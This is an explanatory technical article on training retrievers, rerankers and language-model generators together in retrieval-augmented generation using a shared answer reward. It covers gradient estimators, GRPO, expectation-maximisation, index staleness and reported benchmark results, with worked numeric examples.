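# Training a retriever and a language model together on one shared reward

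## What does it mean to train a retriever and a generator on one reward?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever picks documents from a large collection, and a language model uses them to answer a question. This gives the system access to facts that the language model never learned or that have changed since its training. Engineers have usually trained the retriever and the language model separately, each on its own task. Joint training updates them in the same process, and both learn from a single score for the final answer.

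### From question to score

To answer the question "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?", a system may need two encyclopedia passages, one that names Steven Spielberg as the director and one that gives his birthplace, Cincinnati. It needs only one of them if its language model can already supply the other fact.

The retriever works first, and it has to be fast because it searches the whole collection of passages. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes a retriever that uses two neural networks. One turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, ahead of time. When a question arrives, the other turns it into a vector, and the retriever returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector. The collection was English Wikipedia, cut into about 21 million passages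 of 100 words, and a retriever typically returns 20 to 100 of them.

A reranker then scores each of these candidates against the question, reorders them and passes the best few to the generator. The generator receives the question and the chosen passages and writes an answer. A program compares that answer with a reference answer and outputs a number. When training uses this number, it is called the outcome reward.

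Suppose the retriever ranks the *Jaws* passage 2nd and the Spielberg passage 9th, the reranker moves both into the top three, and the generator writes "Cincinnati, Ohio". The reference answer is "Cincinnati". Exact match gives 1 only if the two strings agree, so it gives 0 here. Token F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. One of the answer's two words is in the reference (precision 1/2), and the answer covers the whole reference (recall 1), so F1 is 2/3. The reading-comprehension dataset *SQuAD* (2016) used both measures, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". A more lenient check gives 1 whenever the reference appears anywhere in the answer. The same correct answer can thus score 0, 2/3 or 1. This matters more in training than in evaluation, because a model trained on exact match learns to drop "Ohio", while one trained on the lenient check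 can list several cities without losing reward.

Other measures grade the documents. Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CrossModalQA*, define them for a question with a set $G$ of gold (known to be needed) documents and a list $R^{(k)}$ of the top $k$ retrieved:

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{|R^{(k)} \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{Hit@}k = 1 \text{ if } |R^{(k)} \cap G| > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

In the example, the retriever's top three passages include one of the two gold passages, so Recall@3 is 0.5 and Hit@3 is 1. After reranking, both are 1. Averages over many questions can hide this difference, and papers also use the names differently. *PAR²-RAG* (2026) uses "Recall@k" for the share of questions with at least one gold document in the list, which is Hit@k in the definition above. Karpukhin and colleagues count a retrieval as successful if any returned passage contains the answer string,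 so a passage about a Cincinnati baseball team would count.

### Separate training and the trouble with relevance

To train a retriever alone, one needs questions paired with passages that somebody has labelled relevant. Karpukhin and colleagues showed the model one relevant passage $p^+$ and several irrelevant ones $p^-_j$ for each question $q$, and minimised

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}},$$

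where sim is the dot product. The loss falls as the relevant passage outscores the others. To train a generator alone, one raises the probability it assigns to the correct answer, given the question and some retrieved passages. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call this combination independent fine-tuning. Nothing in the retriever's loss depends on whether the generator then answers correctly.

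Documents that are relevant to a question often don't help answer it. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) took passages marked as relevant in three standard test collections and had a language model grade whether each contained evidence that directly helps answer the question. The share that did was 63.4% in SciFact, 43.4% in TREC-COVID and 18.6% in NFCorpus. The rest were on topic or offered partial evidence at best.

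A passage with good evidence can still fail to help a particular generator. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define a passage's usefulness as the generator's accuracy with it minus its accuracy without any passage. They tested four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On two of their datasets, only about half of the passages that people had marked as gold were useful to a given model. One reason is that the models answered some questions correctly without a passage, so no passage could count as useful on those questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this was true of 25% to 36% of questions. But even with the gold passages, the same models got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Passages selected for their usefulness to one model also helped other models less than the gold passages did.

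The motive for a shared reward is that, if a passage's usefulness depends on the generator, the generator's success seems a better training signal for the retriever than a relevance label. This argument is reasonable, but it is not proof that answers will improve. Karpukhin and colleagues found that better retrieval by the ordinary measures led to better answers. Ghosh and colleagues found that training retrievers on their evidence grades did not reliably improve retrieval. When they used the grades to filter what the generator received, one automatic judge rated the answers better and another rated them essentially the same. However, their grades came from a separate model rather than from the generator's own success, so the experiment does not directly test a shared reward.

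### The joint objective

Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, write the goal of joint training for their system, CoRAG, as follows:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D \sim S_\theta(\cdot \mid q, \mathcal{D}),\; \hat a \sim G_\phi(\cdot \mid q, D)}\big[R(a^*, \hat a)\big].$$

Here $q$ is the question and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of candidates from the retriever. The reranker $S$, with parameters $\theta$, draws a smaller set $D$ from the candidates. The generator $G$, with parameters $\phi$, draws an answer $\hat a$ given the question and $D$. The reward $R$ compares that answer with the correct one, $a^*$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all these random draws, and training adjusts $\theta$ and $\phi$ to maximize it. The formula has no term for relevance and no parameters for the first-stage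 retriever, which only supplies the candidates. Papers that describe "training the retriever" with such an objective often train a reranker instead.

A small made-up case shows how the two parts meet in the formula. Let the reranker choose between a good document set, with probability $p$, and a bad one. Let the generator answer correctly 80% of the time from the good set and 30% of the time from the bad set, where it has to rely on memory. The expected reward is

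$$J = 0.8\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.5\,p.$$

The reranker's incentive is the slope, 0.5, which measures how much difference the documents make to the generator's answers and depends only on the generator.

### Policies, gradients and GRPO

Reinforcement learning treats each part as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in a given situation. The generator's actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and its situation is the question, the documents and the answer so far. The reranker's actions are choices of documents.

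Nobody can compute the average in the objective exactly, since the possible answers are far too many. A policy-gradient method samples some actions instead, looks at the rewards, and shifts probability toward the actions that did well. In simplified form, the rule that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

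Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. The weight $A$, called the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the made-up case with $p = 0.5$, the average reward is 0.55, so choosing the good set has an expected advantage of +0.25 and choosing the bad set has one of −0.25.

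The method needs an estimate of that average. Older algorithms trained a second network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. It samples a group of outputs for the same input, scores them all, and uses the group as its own yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

With four sampled answers and rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, even tokens that had no effect on whether it was right. Two mechanisms keep the updates small. One removes the incentive to push an output's probability further once it has moved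 a set fraction from its value at sampling time, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all four answers are wrong because the documents lack the needed fact, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that question. Similarly, the reranker learns nothing if every document set leads to a right answer. The reranker also needs a group of different document sets to compare, and scoring each set takes at least one run of the generator.

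### A game with one payoff

The reranker and the generator are playing a game in the mathematical sense, because each one's policy affects the other's results. They are the players, the policies they could adopt are their strategies, and the expected reward $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the payoff. Both receive the same payoff, so this is a common-payoff game. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe their system, MMOA-RAG, as fully cooperative in this sense, although each part also receives a separate small penalty for malformed output.

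A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. In this game that means a pair $(\theta^*, \phi^*)$ such that

$$J(\theta^*,\phi^*) \ge J(\theta,\phi^*) \;\text{ for every } \theta, \qquad J(\theta^*,\phi^*) \ge J(\theta^*,\phi) \;\text{ for every } \phi.$$

Because the reranker and the generator receive the same reward, neither can gain at the other's expense. The best possible pair of policies is always a Nash equilibrium, because if either model could raise the reward by changing only its own policy, the pair would not be the best.

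An equilibrium is not necessarily the best joint behaviour, so finding the best one remains a problem. Suppose the reranker can put the key document first or last, and the generator can rely mainly on the first or last document. They earn a reward of 0.8 if both choose "first", 0.6 if both choose "last", and 0.2 if their choices differ. If both have settled on "last", they are in equilibrium, because either one switching alone would lower the reward to 0.2, even though switching together would raise it to 0.8. Gradient training may not even reach an equilibrium, since it can stop wherever no small change improves the reward.

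Dividing the credit is a separate difficulty, because one score covers both the reranker's choice of documents and the generator's answer. In the example with the good and bad document sets, the generator is right 30% of the time from the bad set, and each of those successes reinforces the reranker's bad choice. Good sets succeed more often, so they earn a higher average score over enough samples, but with few samples the reranker can learn to prefer the bad set.

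Each part also learns while the other keeps changing. Suppose the generator improves at answering from memory until it is right 80% of the time with either set of documents. The slope of 0.5 falls to zero, and choosing good documents no longer increases the reward, even though the reward function is the same. With exact gradients and tiny steps, this would not by itself disrupt learning, because the two updates together would be a single step uphill on $J$. But real training estimates the gradient from samples, and success rates measured with an earlier generator may be wrong for the current one.

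One way to avoid this problem is to freeze one part while training the other. *Re³Rank* (2026) did this in a comparison experiment on a ranking system, in which a generator writes reasoning about the documents and a scorer ranks them. Its reinforcement-learning variant trained the generator on the ranking quality that a frozen scorer achieved, on the grounds that reinforcement learning needs a fixed reward. The reward stayed around 0.60 through all 200 updates. Because the reward depended on the scorer, training the scorer at the same time would have changed the reward for the same generator output. In a system that compares answers with a reference, the scoring method stays fixed even when both parts train, so each part only has to cope with changes in the other.

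### Which parts actually learn

Papers use the terms "cooperation" and "joint optimisation" for training set-ups that differ in this respect, and results from one set-up may not hold for another.

Joint training proper changes two separate models. CoRAG, for example, updates a reranker and a generator on the same reward. Lawton and colleagues also train a retriever and a generator together, passing gradients through the whole pipeline, but in the retriever they update only the network that encodes questions and leave the stored passage vectors unchanged. All three problems of the common-payoff game arise in joint training of this kind.

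Training one part while the other is frozen is simpler than training both together. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) freezes its document selector while the generator learns with GRPO, so that the generator gets used to the imperfect evidence it will meet in use. The frozen part belongs to the learner's environment, as a fixed search engine would, and only one policy receives the credit. At best, the learner adapts well to that particular partner, and if the partner is poor, it may learn to cope with poor documents. Alternating between the parts, as in the two-phase training that Lawton and colleagues test, repeats this situation with the roles reversed.

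Finally, one model can play both roles. In MMOA-RAG, a single language model rewrites the question, selects documents and writes the answer, with a different prompt for each role, while the first-stage retriever stays fixed. Chen and colleagues call the roles agents, which fits how they assign rewards. But the roles share their parameters, so $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the same numbers, and an update that improves the answers also changes how the model selects documents. Training one role can therefore improve or harm the other. The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that each role can change while the other stays fixed, which is impossible here unless someone first copies the model and trains the copies separately.

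## How does a score on the answer change what is retrieved?

The outcome reward scores the generator's words, so the generator can learn from it directly. The retriever only chooses the documents. Improving that choice requires working out how different documents would have changed the answer, which the usual method for training neural networks cannot do.

### The obstacle

Training by backpropagation calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error, then moves each parameter in the direction that reduces it. This only works if tiny changes affect the error. Suppose a retriever scores three passages 2.1, 1.9 and 0.4 and passes on the best one. If training raises the second score to 1.95, the first passage still wins and the generator receives exactly the same input. If the second score passes 2.1, the generator receives a different passage and the reward jumps. The slope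 of the reward with respect to the scores is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Zamani and Bendersky (2024), in *Stochastic RAG*, call this selection step a major challenge for training the whole system.

The usual solution is to make the choice random during training. If the retriever picks each passage with some probability, a small change in a passage's score slightly changes the probabilities and therefore the average reward. This gives the average reward a slope with respect to the scores, which a single choice doesn't have.

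### The gradient on a document's score

Let the retriever give document $d$ the score $s_d$ and draw one document with the softmax probabilities

$$\pi_d = \frac{e^{s_d}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Let $R_d$ be the expected reward when the generator receives document $d$. The average reward is $J = \sum_j \pi_j R_j$. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one score takes probability away from every other document:

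$$\frac{\partial \pi_j}{\partial s_d} = \pi_j\,(\mathbf{1}[j=d] - \pi_d),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=d]$ is 1 if $j$ and $d$ are the same document and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $R_j$ and summing over all documents gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_d} = \pi_d R_d - \pi_d \sum_j \pi_j R_j = \pi_d\,(R_d - J).$$

Training raises the retriever's score for a document if the document leads to better answers than the retriever's current average, and lowers it if the answers are worse. Because this score is a smooth function of the retriever's parameters, ordinary backpropagation can compute how to change them. Updating the retriever requires only the generator's success rate with each document, so there is no need to differentiate the generator.

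Take three documents:

| Document | Probability $\pi_d$ | Reward $R_d$ | Gradient $\pi_d(R_d - J)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.080 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.132 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.052 |

The average reward is $J = 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.36$. Adding each gradient to its document's score changes the probabilities to about 0.46, 0.34 and 0.19, and the average reward rises to 0.39. Document 1 gives better answers than Document 3, but its score falls further because the retriever picks it more often.

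The factor $\pi_d$ also slows learning when the retriever rarely picks the good documents, even if they would greatly improve the answers. In the earlier example with one good and one bad document set, where the retriever picks the good set with probability $p$, the gradient on the good set's score is $0.5\,p(1-p)$. This is 0.125 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.005 at $p = 0.01$, when the retriever almost always picks the bad set.

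The rewards $R_d$ depend on the generator as well as the documents, so the gradients shrink if the generator learns to answer from memory. If the three rewards become 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.73 and the gradients are −0.015, +0.021 and −0.006. The generator still answers correctly 80% of the time with Document 2, but the gradient on that document's score is about a sixth of what it was.

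The generator's training depends on the retriever in turn. The gradient for the generator's parameters $\phi$ is $\sum_d \pi_d \nabla_\phi R_d$, which weights each document by how often the retriever picks it. In the example, Document 1 gets half of the weight, and the document that helps most gets only 30%.

### Likelihood in place of reward

The first systems of this kind did not score generated answers at all. They maximised the probability of the reference answer $y$ to a question $x$, averaged over documents:

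$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_d \pi_d\, p(y \mid x, d).$$

This is $J$ with $p(y \mid x, d)$ in place of $R_d$. Training maximises its logarithm, and the derivative of a logarithm divides by the quantity inside it, so the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial s_d} = \pi_d\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, d)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right).$$

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) derived this expression in *REALM* to explain what their retriever learns. By Bayes' rule, it equals the posterior probability of document $d$ once the answer is known, minus its prior probability $\pi_d$. If the rewards in the table were likelihoods, the posteriors would be 0.278, 0.667 and 0.056, and the gradients would be −0.222, +0.367 and −0.144. These gradients have the same signs as before, but each is $1/0.36$ times as large.

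This factor matters most for hard questions. If all three likelihoods were ten times smaller, the gradient of $J$ would be too, but the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ would not change. Guu and colleagues give an example in which the model must fill in "Fermat" in a sentence about triangles and the prime number 3. BERT, a language model without retrieval, gave the word a probability of about $10^{-14}$. A passage about 257 being a Fermat prime raised it to 1.0, almost 8 times the average of 0.129 over the retrieved documents, so training pushed this passage's retrieval score up strongly.

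Computing the likelihood of the reference answer takes little compute, because the generator can do it without writing an answer. But likelihood differs from the outcome reward. For example, if the reference is "Cincinnati", a passage that makes the generator more likely to write "Cincinnati, Ohio" can lower the likelihood of the reference, even though a lenient check would accept the longer answer.

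### Summing over the top documents

Running the generator on every passage is impractical when there are millions of them. REALM searched just over 13 million passages but summed over only the few with the highest probability, which Guu and colleagues argue is reasonable if most documents have a probability near zero. When they trained the system to fill in names and dates removed from ordinary text, each sum covered eight candidates, including an empty document for cases where retrieval was unnecessary. They had first trained the retriever on a simpler task, because a generator that starts with unrelated documents learns to ignore them.

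After further training on questions, REALM answered 40.4% of Natural Questions correctly by exact match. An earlier system, ORQA, scored 33.3% with the same question training but without the joint pre-training. On development data, the pre-trained retriever alone was enough for most of the gain. It scored 37.4% with ORQA's language model, compared with 38.2% for the full REALM system and 31.3% for ORQA.

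Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, applied the idea to a model that writes free text, and gave RAG its name. They used five or ten documents in training and compared two formulas. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single document lies behind the whole answer, while RAG-Token lets each token draw on a different one:

$$p_{\text{Seq}}(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{d \in \text{top-}k} \pi_d \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, d, y_{<i}), \qquad p_{\text{Tok}}(y \mid x) \approx \prod_i \sum_{d \in \text{top-}k} \pi_d\, p(y_i \mid x, d, y_{<i}),$$

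where $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Suppose an answer has two tokens and the retriever gives two documents a probability of 0.5 each. With document A the generator gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and with document B 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.09, and RAG-Token gives it 0.25. In one of the paper's examples, RAG-Token wrote a sentence naming two Hemingway novels, drawing on one document for *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms*. But neither formula lets the generator read two documents together. RAG-Token only mixes predictions made from each one separately.

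Training the retriever's question encoder instead of keeping it frozen raised RAG-Sequence's score on Natural Questions from 41.2% to 44.0%, and RAG-Token's from 37.8% to 43.5%. These gains came on top of earlier training with relevance labels. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the trained retriever did slightly worse than BM25, a standard word-matching formula.

The top-$k$ sum has no sampling noise, but it is biased because it leaves documents out. Suppose the rewards in the three-document example were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, so that the best document is the least likely one. The full gradient on Document 1 is then −0.045, because its reward of 0.2 is below the average of 0.29. If a system keeps only the top two documents and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, the average falls to 0.1625 and the gradient on Document 1 becomes +0.023. Training then promotes Document 1 when it should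 demote it, and Document 3 receives no update.

### Expectation-maximisation

By 2021, generators could read dozens of passages together, and the one-document formulas no longer described how such systems worked. Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever for Open-Domain Question Answering*, adapted expectation-maximisation (EM) to this case. EM is a general method for models with a hidden variable, here the set of documents that supports the answer. It alternates between estimating the hidden variable and updating the parameters as if the estimate were correct. Their system, EMDR², maximises

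$$\log p(y \mid x, D_K) + \log \sum_{d \in D_K} \text{sg}\big[p(y \mid x, d)\big]\, \pi_d,$$

where $D_K$ is the set of top $K$ documents, 50 in the experiments.

The term on the left trains the generator on all 50 documents together. The retriever selects them without access to the answer, as it must in use, so the generator trains on the kind of input it will later receive. The term on the right trains the retriever. For each document, the generator computes the probability of the reference answer from that document alone. The gradient on the document's score is the likelihood formula again, restricted to $D_K$. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the generator's probabilities as constants, so this term does not train the generator to work from single documents.

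This is a compromise, since the generator uses the documents together but the retriever receives credit for each one alone. In the *Jaws* question, suppose the generator gives "Cincinnati" a probability of 0.1 with only the *Jaws* passage, 0.4 with only the Spielberg passage and 0.9 with both. If the retriever gives the two passages equal probability, the average is 0.25 and the gradient on the *Jaws* passage is $0.5\,(0.1/0.25 - 1) = -0.3$. Training therefore makes the retriever less likely to select the *Jaws* passage, although adding it to the Spielberg passage would more than double the probability of the right answer.

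EMDR² scored 52.5% on Natural Questions, against 50.4% for the best version that trained the retriever first and the generator afterwards. It also led by about two to three points on the other two datasets. When the retriever started without relevance labels, joint training raised recall among the top 50 passages from 66.4% to 86.3%. A retriever that started with labels went from 82.3% to the same 86.3%, so feedback from the generator could replace relevance labels on these datasets.

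Sachan and colleagues also tried a target for the retriever that still rewarded helpful documents but used only the generator's probabilities and ignored $\pi_d$. In development tests, this lowered accuracy by half a point on Natural Questions, but on WebQuestions, a much smaller dataset, training diverged and accuracy was 28.8% instead of 49.9%.

### Drawing whole lists

Zamani and Bendersky took a different approach to multiple documents. Their retriever draws a list of $k$ documents one at a time, without replacement, so that a list has probability

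$$p(d_1, \dots, d_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_{d_i}}{1 - \sum_{j<i} \pi_{d_j}}.$$

With the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the list "Document 2, then Document 1" has probability $0.3 \times 0.5/0.7 \approx 0.21$. A program can draw lists with exactly these probabilities quickly by adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to every score and keeping the $k$ documents with the highest totals. The generator reads the whole list at once.

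The gradient still has to pass through the selection of the $k$ highest totals. Stochastic RAG handles this with straight-through estimation, as *Re³Rank* does in its ranking system. The program makes a hard choice of documents when producing an answer, but calculates the gradient as if it had used the smooth softmax weights. The estimate is biased because it is the slope of a function that the system did not compute, and the random noise adds variance. It is useful only if the smooth version responds to changes in much the same way as the hard choice.

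The method can use any answer score, including exact match and F1. It averages the score over possible answers, which introduces another approximation. Every 10,000 training steps, the current model generates 100 likely answers to each upcoming question, and training uses ten of them, always including the reference. By the end of each period, the model that generated the candidate answers is 10,000 steps out of date.

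With a generator of 3 billion parameters, Stochastic RAG scored higher than the same system without this training on all seven datasets tested. The score on Natural Questions rose from 51.1 to 53.0, and the smallest gain was 0.3 points, on FEVER. The training reward was the benchmark's own score, which counts an answer only if the retriever also returned the labelled source documents. The gains therefore show that the method can optimise such a score, but not that a reward on the answer alone would have been enough.

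### Joint stochastic approximation

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, argue that earlier gradient estimates were either biased or too noisy. They include the top-$k$ sum, straight-through estimation and the variational method of a system called VRAG. VRAG trains an extra retriever that sees the answer as well as the question, and uses it to approximate the posterior. Their own system, JSA-RAG, also has this extra posterior retriever, but checks its suggestions against the other two components:

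1. The posterior retriever proposes a passage $h$ with probability $q(h \mid x, y)$.
2. The system computes the weight $w(h) = \pi_h\, p(y \mid x, h) / q(h \mid x, y)$, which is high if the ordinary retriever and the generator favour the passage more than the posterior retriever does.
3. It accepts the proposal with probability $\min\{1, w(h)/w(h')\}$, where $h'$ is the previous passage, and otherwise keeps $h'$.
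4. After 50 rounds, it treats the resulting passages as if they were labels and trains all three components on them.

Suppose the posterior retriever proposes the three documents in the example equally often. Their weights are then proportional to 0.10, 0.24 and 0.02. A proposed move from Document 1 to Document 2 always succeeds, a move back succeeds 42% of the time, and a move from Document 2 to Document 3 succeeds 8% of the time. In the long run, the system holds Documents 1, 2 and 3 for 28%, 67% and 6% of the time, matching the posteriors computed earlier. Training on documents sampled this way therefore gives, on average, the exact likelihood gradient.

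That guarantee holds only after enough rounds and only for the passages being considered. The system computes its probabilities over the top ten passages from the ordinary retriever and the top ten from the posterior retriever, at most 20 in all. The posterior retriever can add passages that the ordinary one missed, which reduces the truncation bias but does not remove it. JSA-RAG took 198 seconds per 100 training steps on one dataset, compared with 148 for the top-$k$ sum.

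In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter generator and obtained these percentages:

| Method | Natural Questions, exact match | TriviaQA, exact match | Natural Questions, Recall@1 | TriviaQA, Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ sum (RAG) | 50.52 | 72.82 | 27.58 | 36.01 |
| VRAG | 49.03 | 72.26 | 26.95 | 36.81 |
| JSA-RAG | 51.05 | 75.23 | 29.23 | 37.39 |

JSA-RAG also led on the other three datasets. The paper reports a 4.1% gain on Natural Questions, but this is relative to VRAG, the weakest of the three methods. Compared with the much simpler top-$k$ sum, the gain is half a point on Natural Questions and 2.4 points on TriviaQA. VRAG's gradients often spiked sharply early in training and JSA-RAG's did not, which supports the claim of lower noise. The paper also notes that earlier work on the Atlas system compared several objectives for joint training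 and found no systematic difference. A better estimate seems to help, but usually by a few points at most.

### Turning success into labels

*OpenRAG* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) trains the retriever on labels derived from the generator's answers, instead of estimating the gradient of the reward. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, stays frozen. For each training question, the initial retriever fetches 100 documents, and the generator answers once with each. A document is labeled positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. The retriever then trains on these labels with a contrastive loss, as it would on relevance labels. Zhou and Chen discard any question for which all 100 answers are correct or all are wrong. Training with the exact gradient would also effectively ignore these questions, because the gradient is zero when all rewards are equal.

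As the retriever changes, it fetches new, unlabeled documents. Generating an answer for each would be slow, so the system uses the probability that the generator gives to the reference answer. For free-form answers, the system labels a new document positive if this probability is higher than for every document that failed earlier, and negative if it is lower than for every document that succeeded. It leaves out the cases in between. The labels are therefore approximate, and they record only success or failure, so a document that helps slightly counts as much as one that helps a lot. The system also labels each document on its own, as EMDR² does.

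OpenRAG shows that training on answers can change what a retriever returns, and that the generator's answers can improve even when the retriever scores worse on a standard retrieval measure. On TriviaQA, with one retrieved document, correct answers rose from 62.0% to 65.8%, while the share of top documents that contained the answer fell from 56.1% to 53.9%. The same happened on Natural Questions when the starting retriever had already been trained on that dataset. Correct answers rose from 42.7% to 44.1%, and retrieval accuracy fell from 49.5% to 47.1%. When the starting retriever had not been trained on the dataset, both measures improved.

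### Sampling and scoring

A policy-gradient method can also estimate the gradient from sampled documents and answers. This estimate is unbiased but very noisy. In the original three-document example, let the reward $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single draw of document $d$ gives the estimate $(r - J)(\mathbf{1}[d=2] - \pi_2)$ for the gradient on Document 2. The expected value of this estimate is the true gradient, 0.132, but single estimates range from −0.25 to +0.45, and the 18% that are negative would lower the best document's score. Averaging about 260 draws reduces the typical error to a tenth of the true value.

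Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*, apply this method to vectors instead of documents. Their system, RELER, samples several random vectors near the question's vector and retrieves the top ten passages for each. A frozen generator writes an answer from each set of passages, and each answer receives a reward, such as its F1 score. RELER compares each reward with the mean of the others and moves the question's vector toward the sampled vectors that scored better. This avoids truncation because RELER searches the whole collection with every sampled vector. However, the gradient estimate is unbiased only for the randomised retriever used in training, and the deployed retriever uses the question's vector without noise.

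Most random changes to a long vector have no effect on the ranking but still add noise to the gradient. Liu and colleagues found a way to average out these irrelevant changes when the candidate passages are fixed, which reduced the variance of the gradient 291- to 590-fold. They could not use it with the full collection, because a change that does not affect the scores of the retrieved passages can still cause a different passage to be retrieved.

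The gains in answer quality were small. With answer F1 as the only reward, average F1 over seven datasets rose from 40.76 to 40.86. It rose by about one point on the two datasets used for training and fell slightly on the other five. A reward that combined answer F1 with relevance labels gave the highest average, 41.10. These figures come from one training run per reward, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance.

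### When the stored index goes out of date

RELER, like the original RAG, trains only the question encoder, because once training changes the document encoder, the passage vectors stored in the index no longer match what the encoder would produce. *Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (Including DPR Retriever) for Question-Answering* (Siriwardhana, Weerasekera and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of updating the index into re-encoding, which runs every passage through the new encoder, and re-indexing, which rebuilds the search structure from the new vectors.

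REALM did both in the background about every 500 training steps, using 16 specialised processors alongside the 64 that did the training. Between updates, the old index selected the candidates, but REALM recomputed their scores with the current encoder before calculating the gradient. A stale index therefore affected which documents received a gradient, but not their scores. Results were still much worse when updates were rare. With an index 30 times as stale, exact match on Natural Questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, below the 31.3% of the baseline without joint pre-training. The share of questions with the right answer among the top five passages fell from 38.5% to 15.1%.

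The time needed to rebuild the index depends mainly on the size of the collection. Cao and colleagues needed less than two minutes to rebuild an index of 68,000 passages, but six hours for 24 million Wikipedia passages. On Wikipedia, rebuilding the index every 100 steps would have added 1,200 hours to a run of 20,000 steps. When they rebuilt it every 2,000 to 5,000 steps instead, the gains were marginal.

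On the small collection, frequent updates improved retrieval far more than a better gradient estimate did. Training the document encoder and rebuilding the index every 100 steps raised Recall@1 from 40.4% to 49.4% for JSA-RAG and from 39.0% to 47.8% for the simple top-$k$ sum. Replacing the top-$k$ sum with JSA-RAG gained less than two points, with or without these updates.

Lewis and colleagues had kept the document encoder fixed because updating it took a lot of computation and they had found it unnecessary for strong results. Siriwardhana and colleagues note that this encoder had already been trained on Wikipedia, which was also the source of the test passages. When they trained it along with the rest of the system on about 20,000 passages from SQuAD, exact match rose from 28.1% to 40.0%. But SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia, so an unfamiliar subject area cannot fully explain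 the gain.

OpenRAG doesn't need to rebuild its index, because the index records only which tokens each passage contains, and those never change. The trained question encoder searches this index for 20 passages, and the current document encoder then rescores them. In Zhou and Chen's comparison, this led to better answers than rebuilding an ordinary index about every 5,000 steps. They attribute the difference to the ordinary index going stale between rebuilds. But the version with the ordinary index also used a different retriever, because the original retriever's vectors were too large for their hardware, so staleness may not explain the whole difference.

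## How are the components trained together with reinforcement learning?

Most systems that train with reinforcement learning leave the first-stage retriever fixed. They train a reranker together with the generator, and some also train a component that writes the search queries.

### The Reinforced Ranker-Reader

*R³* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early example, the Reinforced Ranker-Reader, before large language models existed. A ranker samples one sentence from those a search engine returned, and a reader copies the answer from it. The ranker's reward is 2 if the answer matches the reference exactly, the F1 score if the two share some words, and −1 if they share none.

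The ranker learns with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that uses the reward in place of the advantage. The reader learns by supervised training on the position of the answer in the passage, so only the ranker uses the reward. Because the reader needs an answer to learn from, training draws only passages that contain the answer string. The ranker then learns to separate passages that answer the question from those that only contain the string. For example, if the question asks for the largest island in the Philippines, a sentence saying that Manila is on Luzon contains the answer string but does not answer the question.

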